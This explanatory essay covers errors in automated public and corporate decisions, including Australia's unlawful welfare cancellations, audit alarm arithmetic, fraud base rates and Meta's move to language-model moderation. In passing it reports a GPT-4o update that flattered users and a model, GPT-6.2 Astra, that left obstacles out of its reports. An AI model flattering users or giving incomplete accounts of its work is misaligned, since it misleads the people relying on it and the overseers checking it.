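If P(Y | X) changes, the correct decision for the same record can change. Researchers call this concept drift or concept shift. Suppose that on 1 April a travel insurer starts covering cancellations caused by strikes. It should refuse a strike claim in March and pay an identical one in April, but a system that nobody has updated will keep refusing these claims.

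An office can detect a change in the mix of claims by counting each type, even without knowing the right answers. Counting doesn't reveal a change in the right answers themselves, because the incoming claims look the same and the system's confidence doesn't drop. According to *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), much of the existing work on distribution shift deals with the mix of cases, and efforts to directly address changes in the right answers are more recent.

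The speed of a change matters too, as does whether it recurs. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial data for testing software, distinguishes abrupt, gradual and recurring changes. A new law is an abrupt change. Burst pipes recur every winter, so a home insurer that tested its system only in summer would have missed them.

### When "must" became "may" in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows how long a change in the right answer can go unnoticed. Many Australians on unemployment benefits have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since July 2018, a largely automated system has tracked whether they do. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits in six months, and two reviews of whether the tasks are suitable, the person enters the "penalty zone". The first failure in this zone costs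 one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks' payment. The third ends the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits. When someone reached a third failure, a Services Australia officer considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer thought they didn't and recorded the failure, the computer immediately cancelled the payment.

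This matched the law at first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that the Act said the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty in these circumstances. An amendment changed "must" to "may" from 8 April 2022, so an officer who had rejected the excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was right for the person. The government's explanatory notes mentioned someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

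Nobody changed the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically until DEWR paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. By then it had made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. The officers' screens and the facts in the files were much as before, but a step that had followed from a fixed rule now required judgment. Under Germany's test of discretion, an authority could have automated the step before the amendment, if another law permitted it, but not afterwards.

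DEWR had drafted the amendment and believed it only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy team thought the lawyers knew that cancellation was automatic, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording implied. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. Four days later DEWR repeated that the bill wasn't meant to change any processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

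The quality checks didn't find the error either. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, which nobody had revised. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions the legislation didn't support. But both agencies assumed automatic cancellation was lawful, so the Ombudsman thought the checks would probably have passed these cases. An audit compares each decision with what the auditor believes is the right answer, so when that belief is out of date, the audit finds few errors however many there are.

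Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023, 17 months after it began, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted on the first warning, but concluded that it knew enough to act by March and had left job seekers to bear the risk.

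### Stopping the system and repairing the damage

An automated system may keep running after officials decide to pause it. On 24 September 2024 DEWR paused a different type of cancellation, which applies when someone whose payment is suspended doesn't contact employment services again within four weeks. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), part of a government-commissioned review, found that another 45 people lost their payments after the pause. DEWR attributed this to errors in its internal processes. Deloitte considered the controls too weak to prevent automated processing that conflicted with the new policy. Deloitte (2025) later apologised to DEWR for the quality of the review's final report, but DEWR had confirmed the 45 cancellations.

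The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) reports that First Nations people made up 46% of the 964, compared with an average of 16% of those using the employment service. About a quarter of the group had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

DEWR set out to compensate people who would have kept their payment if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000, or roughly A$1,450 each. This suggests that most of the cancellations were wrong in outcome as well as procedure. The Ombudsman still found the approach unfair, because people had to find old evidence and claim separately for further losses, such as borrowing costs, even though the agencies had made the mistake.

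According to DEWR, some penalties resumed on 26 October 2026, namely payment cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that DEWR cited "necessary IT changes" and improved guidance and training. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objects that the resumed rules had ended more than 80,000 payments in one year before the pause. Digital safeguards that Parliament required in 2022 were still in draft.

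The type of cancellation that hit the 964 people remains on hold. Duggan, who heads DEWR, expects it to resume in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Duggan says the government has committed to human involvement in key parts of the process. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that someone will consider each person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness, before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment for these failures.

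### Claimants who adapt

The right answer can also change without any new law. An insurer's system might approve small claims whenever the photos and receipts fit the description, a rule that worked well enough when convincing fakes took skill to make. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reports that people can now doctor photos and invent paperwork with a few taps, and that insurers say their defences haven't kept pace. According to O'Hanlon's *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused* (2026), the British insurer Aviva stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025, as fraudsters increasingly used AI-generated images and documents.

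A record amount of detected fraud could partly reflect better detection, but a photo of a dented car is weaker evidence than it used to be. A file that would almost certainly have been genuine a few years ago may now need a second look, even though nothing in it looks different.

Honest people are changing their habits as well. *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, an opinion article by Hughes (2026), describes consumers increasingly using generative AI to navigate claims. Once anyone can produce a detailed, orderly account, such an account is much weaker evidence of honesty. A system that instead treats stock phrases as a sign of fraud may start refusing honest people who had help with their writing.

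Some changes happen because the work was automated. If claimants learn that a system pays anything under £500 without questions, the office can expect more claims for £490. Tests before the launch couldn't have included those extra claims, because nobody yet had a reason to make them.

### Updates and repairs

Suppliers also change their models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more likely to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The results of its routine tests had looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured this tendency. An office using ChatGPT to assess complaints could have received different assessments of similar complaints that week.

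Offices that choose to upgrade seem to run a similar risk, since GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles out of its reports. Staying on a fixed version helps, but usually only until the supplier retires it.

Repairs can cause errors in older software too. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) lists two defects that had kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long since 2018. DEWR's August 2023 fix introduced a new defect, which left 73 people in the penalty zone after the removal of a demerit that had helped put them there. DEWR fixed that defect in April 2024. Deloitte found that programmers had repeatedly bypassed the system's central set of rules to make quick changes, leaving thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code, so further changes were likely to cause more errors.

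### Systems that create their own data

The same defects show how a system can alter its own future data. The system recorded whether someone was in the penalty zone, then used that record to decide the penalty for their next failure. If it wrongly kept someone in the zone, that person could lose money for a failure that should only have earned a demerit, and the decision would look correct to anyone who trusted the record.

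Systems that learn from past cases can do this on a larger scale. Suppose an insurer gets 10,000 claims from a northern town and 10,000 from a southern one, and 2% are fraudulent in each. Investigators check a random 1,000 northern claims and 500 southern ones, and find 20 and 10 frauds. If developers train the system on the number of frauds found in each town, it will rate northern claims as twice as risky and send more investigators north. They will find still more fraud there, which will seem to confirm the rating.

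Dividing by the number of claims checked would correct this, since that rate is 2% in both towns. But this works only if the investigators chose claims at random. When the system chooses them, the office learns little about the claims it didn't check.

### How quickly an audit detects a change

An office can watch for such changes by auditing a random sample every week. Suppose its system decides 20,000 cases a week and gets 1% of them wrong. Auditors who check 400 of them should expect to find about four errors. If the office sets an alarm at 10 errors, chance alone would trigger it about once every two and a half years.

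Now the true error rate doubles to 2%. The auditors expect eight errors a week, which is still below the alarm. The number they find roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, so the chance of finding at least 10 in a given week is

1 − e⁻⁸ × (1 + 8 + 8²/2! + … + 8⁹/9!) ≈ 0.28

The alarm therefore takes an average of 1/0.28, or about three and a half, weeks to sound. The system makes 200 extra errors a week, so it makes about 700 in that time. There is a 7% chance that eight weeks pass without an alarm, by which time the system has made 1,600 extra errors.

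The office could set the alarm lower, but it would then have to investigate more false alarms:

| Alarm set at | False alarms while the rate is 1% | Chance of an alarm each week at 2% | Average wait | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | one every 20 weeks | 55% | 1.8 weeks | 365 |
| 10 errors | one every 2.5 years | 28% | 3.5 weeks | 700 |
| 12 errors | one every 23 years | 11% | 9 weeks | 1,800 |

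Slow changes are a bigger problem than these figures suggest. If the error rate rises only to 1.25%, the alarm at 10 errors takes about 32 weeks to sound. The system makes 50 extra errors a week, which adds up to 1,600 by then, more than twice as many as when the rate doubled. Adding up the excess errors over several weeks, as factories have long done with cumulative sum charts, reveals small, lasting increases sooner.

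All of this assumes that auditors finish each case within the week. If they need a month to get payslips from employers, a doubled error rate adds about 800 more errors before anyone sees the count.

Even a prompt audit of this kind would have helped little in Australia. Deloitte reports that the compliance system suspended payments to about 195,000 people in the last quarter of 2024, or 15,000 a week. The unlawful cancellations had averaged about eight a week. At those rates, a weekly random sample of 400 suspensions and cancellations would have included an unlawful cancellation once every four or five weeks, and an auditor who knew only the old rule would have passed it. When the law changed, the office needed someone to ask whether its idea of a correct decision had to change too.

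### Whether staff would have done better

Defenders of automation can reply that staff also miss rule changes, and the Australian evidence largely supports them. The Ombudsman found that the officers who rejected people's excuses didn't consider the new discretion either. Someone at Services Australia had spotted the missing "must" before the law passed, but the agency accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would change. DEWR didn't publish revised guidelines for the companies that supervise job seekers until June 2025, eleven months after it had stopped the first type of cancellation. Staff working from outdated guidance would presumably have cancelled many of the same payments by hand.

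The comparison isn't quite fair to the officers, though. The computer cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded a failure, so they never decided separately whether to cancel it. An officer who had to cancel each payment personally might have hesitated over someone who came in that afternoon, much as officers before Robodebt had used averaging selectively. Nobody has tested this. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) says that Deloitte's review didn't examine human decision-making, so the review offers no comparison.

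Software has an advantage when a new rule is clear. Once a programmer has entered the right benefit rate, every claimant gets it the next day, whereas some staff may use the old figure for weeks. Software had no such advantage with the 2022 amendment, because the law gave no formula for when someone should lose their income for missing an appointment.

The reply is therefore a better defence of automation than of choosing tasks by how routine they are. If staff would also have missed the change, that is partly because the work still felt routine to them.

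## Small error rates at high volume, and the test of content moderation

At a fixed error rate, mistakes grow in proportion to the number of cases. An office that gets 1% of its cases wrong makes 5 mistakes in 500 cases and 50,000 in 5 million. A thousand clerks with the same error rate would make just as many mistakes as a machine, so high volume alone is not a reason against automation. It becomes one when automation creates the volume, as it did with Robodebt.

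### Errors that arrive together

Suppose an office decides claims in weekly batches of 10,000 and over the years gets 1% of them wrong, an average of 100 a week. How far a single week strays from 100 depends on whether the errors share causes. The usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation:

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

Here n is the size of the batch, p is the error rate, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors in any two cases. The correlation is 0 if a mistake in one case doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, and 1 if the cases in a batch are always all right or all wrong.

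With ρ at 0, the standard deviation is about 10, so nearly every week has between 70 and 130 errors. With ρ at 0.01, the standard deviation is about 100, although the average is the same. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice when comparing two cases, but it has a large effect on the weekly total because each case is correlated with 9,999 others.

For example, 99 weeks with about 90 errors each, followed by a week with 1,090, would produce this correlation. A manager who looked at any of the first 99 weeks would think the system slightly better than it is.

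An audit drawn from a single week has the same weakness. At this correlation, 3,000 cases from one batch carry about as much information on the long-run error rate as 97 independent ones. If the audit found no errors, the upper limit on that rate would be very roughly 3%, not the 0.1% that the rule of three gives for 3,000 independent cases. Spreading the 3,000 checks over many weeks avoids most of the problem.

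A thousand errors in the same week usually do more harm than a thousand scattered ones. Suppose every wrongly refused person appeals, and the appeals staff can handle 300 cases a week. They would clear an ordinary week's errors in a day or two, but 1,000 errors from a single week would take them almost a month, and people would go without money in the meantime. Errors with a shared cause also tend to hit the same sort of person, as the border crossers in Northern Ireland found.

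Mistakes that share a cause are easier to deal with in one respect. If someone looks into them, a single investigation may be enough for a thousand mistakes, whereas unrelated mistakes each need their own.

People make correlated errors too, since they share training and guidance. Michigan's staff, for example, applied the same averaging rule as the computer. But when staff rely on their own judgement, they tend to err in different directions, like the insurance underwriters whose prices differed by 55%. This variation is unfair to individual customers, but it makes it unlikely that all the staff will get the same case wrong at the same time. That protection is lost when a single model decides every case.

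### Looking for something rare

Fraud checks and content moderation both search a mass of innocent cases for a few guilty ones. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a system detects 90% of the frauds but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the honest claims:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

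Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged claims, about 15%, are fraudulent. The supplier could still truthfully call the system 95% accurate, because it gets 94,950 of the 100,000 claims right. (A system that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.)

A 15% chance of fraud is a good reason to review a claim but a very bad reason to refuse it. If a second test of the flagged claims were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, 810 frauds and about 250 honest claims would remain flagged, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But a second system that uses the same records will probably flag many of the same honest people.

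Harmful posts are rarer still. Bullying made up about 0.07% to 0.08% of the content people viewed on Facebook in early 2025, according to Meta figures reported by TechRound. Suppose that 800 of every million posts are bullying and that a system removes 720 of them. For nine in ten of its removals to be correct, it can remove only 80 of the 999,200 harmless posts, or about one in 12,500. A false alarm rate that would be very good in a benefits office can therefore be far too high for a social network.

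### Fifty steps in a row

An AI agent that processes a claim from start to finish may take dozens of steps, such as opening a file, copying a date and looking up a rate. If each works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, a task of 50 steps succeeds with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. To finish 95% of such tasks without a failure, the agent needs each step to work 99.9% of the time. A manager who judged each step separately would have called all fifty routine and nearly all of them reliable.

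The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a failed step. An agent that notices a failure and repeats the step will succeed more than 60% of the time. The success rate is also higher when failures are correlated. If one file in a hundred is corrupt and makes every step fail, each step still works 99% of the time on average, but 99% of the tasks succeed. The errors to worry about are those no later step can detect. A wrong start date entered in step 4 can pass through the remaining 46 steps and lead to a refusal that shows no sign of the error.

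### When the reviewers went home in 2020

Social media companies have tried this at a much higher volume than any benefits office handles. A moderator compares posts with written rules all day, deciding on each within seconds or minutes. The work is routine by almost any definition, though some of the rules take judgement to apply.

In March 2020 the pandemic closed many of the offices where reviewers for YouTube and Facebook worked. YouTube had normally let software flag videos and asked people to confirm most removals. With far fewer people, it could either remove less or let the software remove more without confirmation. It chose to remove more, and said in a company blog post that August that it had accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as child safety and violent extremism. YouTube's transparency reports give the results:

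| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 49% |

The reversal rate doubled to 49%, but uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so this is not the error rate for all removals. YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed, up from 0.7%. The true error rate was presumably between 1.4% and 49%, a range too wide to be very useful.

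These figures aren't a clean comparison of people with machines either. YouTube deliberately lowered its threshold for removing videos at the same time as it removed the human check, so part of the increase in errors came from the lower threshold. It also limited the damage by putting extra staff on appeals and, in most cases, giving no strike (a mark that counts towards closing a channel) for a video that nobody had reviewed. By September it was bringing back more human review.

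Facebook's enforcement report for the second quarter shows that removals for hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, which the company credited to better automatic detection in several languages. But removals of posts about suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to 911,000. Facebook relied heavily on people to judge that material, and its software searched for copies of the posts they had identified. Without the reviewers, the software had fewer examples to match.

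Facebook couldn't always offer appeals that spring, so the number of appeals fell sharply. An outsider who used appeals to measure errors might have concluded that the company had become more accurate.

### Fifty-three million mistakes

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules and aimed its automated enforcement mainly at the most serious violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures on precision, the share of removals that are correct. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, with over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the quarter.

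Together that is about 53 million, or well over half a million a day. Meta instead emphasized that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures are correct, because people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter. But the precision figure is more useful to someone whose post has just been removed, because it puts the chance that Meta was wrong at roughly one in ten.

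90% precision is hard to achieve because harmful posts are so rare. Meta also said that its weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% since January. Some of that fall probably came from moderating less. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report on platform transparency, cites a study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that found Meta had cut content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. A company that removes a quarter as many posts with the same accuracy will make about a quarter as many wrongful removals.

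Violent and graphic material rose to about 0.09% of viewed content on Facebook in early 2025. TechRound reports that Meta attributed part of the rise to tuning its filters to reduce false removals.

The improvement was not steady. Meta wrote in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its rate of mistakes had stayed consistent in the last quarter of 2025, except for the number of false positives, which had increased by over 100%. The rate can stay steady while the count doubles if the number of removals also doubles, but the exception is still odd because false positives are the mistakes that users complain about.

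The EU's Digital Services Act should eventually give outsiders better evidence. It requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and very large platforms must break these down by official EU language. It also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, so platforms cannot use software alone to settle them. Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) for Facebook covers January to June 2025, before Meta's largest change.

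### The handover to language models

Meta (2026) announced that change in March. Over the next few years, it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules across its apps and rely less on outside companies that supply human reviewers. According to the announcement, some work is "better-suited to technology, like repetitive reviews of graphic content". People would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals by users whose accounts Meta has disabled.

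This division seems sensible, and it combines the rule of automating routine tasks first with the harm-based view. But Meta's next example of work suited to machines was moderating drug sales and scams, which is among the least routine moderation work because offenders constantly change their tactics. Meta argues that software can adapt faster than a workforce can, which may well be true, as it has been for spam filters. An office therefore could not follow Meta's policy by choosing tasks to automate based on whether they stay the same.

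The company reported that, in early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It said they also caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. One system stopped an account theft after detecting a login from a new place, a new password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a human reviewer.

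Automation may also spare human reviewers trauma, a harm that a comparison of error rates leaves out. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on the dilemma that the public disapproves when companies traumatise people by making them watch the worst material online, but also complains about lost jobs and accountability when a machine does the work.

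Meta quickly handed review work to language models, which had replaced people for about half of all review requests by June, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, who cites the Financial Times. Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, though the company says its reason is quality rather than cost.

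Meta's main evidence is a comparison with people. In a statement reproduced in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said that its new systems had averaged 13% fewer mistakes than people in recent tests and had found 10% more real violations. The combination matters because a system can make fewer false accusations by missing more violations, which these systems apparently didn't do.

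Still, 13% is a modest gain at this volume, since it would leave about 46 million of the 53 million wrongful removals of late 2025. In its statement, Meta also gives no figures by language or type of content and doesn't explain how it decided which answers were right. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the tests used similar decisions as the answer key, a mistake that reviewers regularly made on appeal would count as correct.

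### Accounts that vanished

Losing an account can do much more harm than losing a post, which is usually minor. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband, based in Portugal, ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

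Athenia Rodney had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years when hackers took over her accounts and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

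Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the Times asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence against the new models, and may even be a reason to replace the old tools faster. They are still evidence against letting any system ban accounts without review when nobody promptly corrects its mistakes. In March Meta had promised that people would play "a key role" in appeals against bans, but not that a person would read each appeal.

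The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation independently, examined a permanent ban for the first time in June. Its decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), upheld the ban because the user had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board also received more than 750 comments, mostly from people who said Meta had banned them wrongly or without explanation. Many said they had been accused of child exploitation, and many believed that software had decided even their appeals.

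The 750 comments show how severe one error can be, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate, because most people who comment on such a case have a grievance. The Board found that Instagram had almost nothing between a mild penalty and a final one. Meta could stop a user from broadcasting live, which many users never do, or it could disable the account. An error in a borderline case could therefore make someone lose everything on the account.

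Meta also made the opposite mistake in the same case. It didn't act promptly on the threats to the journalist, who had to complain through people she knew at the company. A system tuned to ban fewer innocent users may leave more people in her position, and an overall error rate doesn't show how many mistakes of each kind it makes.

### The autumn elections

In October 2026 Brazil was electing a president and the United States was preparing for its midterm elections. On 17 October the No Kings coalition, a US protest movement, held a day of action to encourage early voting. Wallace reports that Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes, starting at about 1:30 in the afternoon, at the height of the events. After the suspension ended, the organisers couldn't get back into the account for several more hours.

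Meta first blamed the takedown on unusually high rates of posting and sharing. The next day, its spokesman wrote that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly taken the account down.

Ninety minutes is a fast correction compared with Michigan's, which took years. But the account's main purpose that day was to reach people during the protest, and restoring it couldn't make up for the lost afternoon. How reversible an error is depends on when it happens, which a system that treats all suspensions alike doesn't account for.

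In Brazil, the campaign of President Lula, who went on to win the election, complained to the electoral court that Meta had restricted his posts and favoured his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It also cited Meta's automatic translation, which had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Bolsonaro. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that it had been treated unfairly too, which is at least as consistent with a malfunction as with deliberate bias. Prosecutors were less convinced by the technical explanation, because the errors differed between the candidates.

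Meta told the court that a person would now review any automatic restriction on either campaign's advertising accounts within two hours. This is a good safeguard, but it requires someone to know in advance which accounts matter. The Oversight Board (2026) complained on 20 October that Meta had left No Kings off its existing list of important civic accounts, which get human review before a severe penalty. The Board also thought Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error.

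Staff who spoke to the Guardian in November described teams with little capacity to step in. Heer quotes the newspaper on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that one employee went to raise problems with particular moderation teams and found that the teams no longer existed. The employees also said that the AI handles nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and that its speed leads to mistakes at a greater scale.

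These sources are unnamed, some may be angry about the layoffs, and their accounts contain no error rates. One outside count is consistent with what they say. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold, though some of the increase may come from more people knowing where to report a takedown. Meta called claims of political bias baseless and pointed out that users can appeal.

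### How the average can improve while the worst days get worse

Meta and its employees may both be right. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes in each batch of 10,000 decisions, give or take 10 or so. An AI system makes 77 mistakes in 99 batches out of 100 and 1,077 in the other one. Its average is

(99 × 77 + 1,077) / 100 = 87

or 13% fewer than the people make. It does better than they do on almost every day and more than ten times worse on the hundredth. A test that averages over all the batches would favour the system, and the staff who had to clean up after the hundredth would remember it differently.

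The average can also hide a group that is worse off all the time. Suppose that people get 1% of decisions wrong in every language. The AI gets 0.8% wrong in the languages that supply 95% of posts and 2.2% wrong in the rest. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 2.2% = 0.87%

which is again 13% lower, although speakers of the smaller languages now face more than twice as many mistakes. Meta says that its systems work in the languages of 98% of people online and adapt to slang and regional code words. That answers the charge that the AI can't read these languages, but not the question of whether it makes more mistakes in them than the human reviewers did.

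The clearest record of a mass failure at Meta involves much older technology. The company keeps digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and software removes any post that matches. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a drawing of police officers beating someone got onto a list for criminal organisations by mistake, even though Meta's process required two reviewers to agree before an image was added. The software then removed copies across Facebook, including one a user had posted 16 months earlier.

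Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had taken the cartoon off the list, and the software was still removing it. The system was wrong about this image every time, and that could have happened even if the list as a whole was 99% accurate. Meta didn't let the Board publish the total number of removals. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that many of the teams in charge of such lists already had strict standards for rechecking flagged entries.

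A human reviewer made the original mistake in the Colombia case. Misjudging the cartoon in an ordinary review would have removed one post, but the reviewer added it to the list, so the same decision applied to every copy, including those posted later.

A language model doesn't copy one decision as literally, because it processes each post separately. That could make it less prone to this kind of failure, and Meta says its new systems understand context better. But a single model can misread the same phrase in every post that contains it, and replacing the model can affect all the decisions at once. According to heise, Meta had been using Google's Gemini and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

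There is no good public evidence yet that the new models have caused mass failures. Meta blamed the No Kings suspension on security systems and the bans reported in the Times on older tools, and it called the Brazilian errors technical. The case against the models rests mainly on the staff accounts and on the arithmetic, which shows only that such failures could happen.

Outsiders could judge Meta's automated moderation better if the company published its worst weeks beside its averages, with separate figures for each language and type of content. The Oversight Board has asked for something like this for years. Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) recounts an early case about breast cancer awareness in which the Board urged Meta to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. In May 2025, Meta admitted in its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle*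 (2025) that it had wrongly removed fifteen more such posts. Medical pictures are a tiny share of the nudity on Meta's platforms, so a filter can misclassify them for years without visibly changing its average error rate.

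## Whether a person checking each case catches the errors

Many safeguards for automated decisions depend on a person reviewing the case. Chaney's bill would have someone check each cancelled welfare payment, and Meta promises that human reviewers will have a key role in appeals against bans. But if reviewers miss most of the machine's mistakes, the organisation pays for reviews and gets much the same results as it would by running the system unsupervised.

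American health insurers have long experience with people checking individual cases, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

### Refusals in batches at Cigna

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, handled some of these refusals. A system called PxDx checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those Cigna accepted for that test or treatment. If it wasn't on the list, one of Cigna's doctors signed the refusal without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to company records, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time.

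Refusing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. The claims were typically for a few hundred dollars, and a proper review could cost as much, so Cigna had previously paid many of them. PxDx made refusals cheap enough to be worthwhile. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

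Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx sped up payment for "certain routine screenings" and didn't stop anyone from getting care, because the review came after the treatment. In later statements, it described PxDx as a way to check the codes on common, low-cost procedures. The published figures don't include how many claims PxDx approved or how many of the refusals were wrong.

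The stakes in each case were fairly low, but the patient bore them. If an insurer applies the threshold rule for escalation but counts only its own costs, it will conclude that almost no refusal needs review. A wrong refusal saves the insurer money unless the patient appeals, and Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, was one of them. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, a requirement that nobody could meet the first time they had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. A person had reviewed his case at the second stage, but had applied a rule that made no sense for it.

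### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns more serious decisions. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients with Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of the federal insurance for older people, sued in November 2023. They allege that the company used the predictions in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for care too early, and that it disciplined staff who did not follow them. They also allege that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

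No court has found that any of this is true. A company spokesperson told Becker's that nH Predict is a guide for planning a patient's care, that the company doesn't use it to decide coverage, and that the lawsuit "has no merit" (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

A judge dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides the state laws behind them, but allowed the claims that the company broke its contracts with patients, since its documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. The company didn't have to disclose the source code. The court did not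 decide whether the company uses the tool to make coverage decisions.

The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong.

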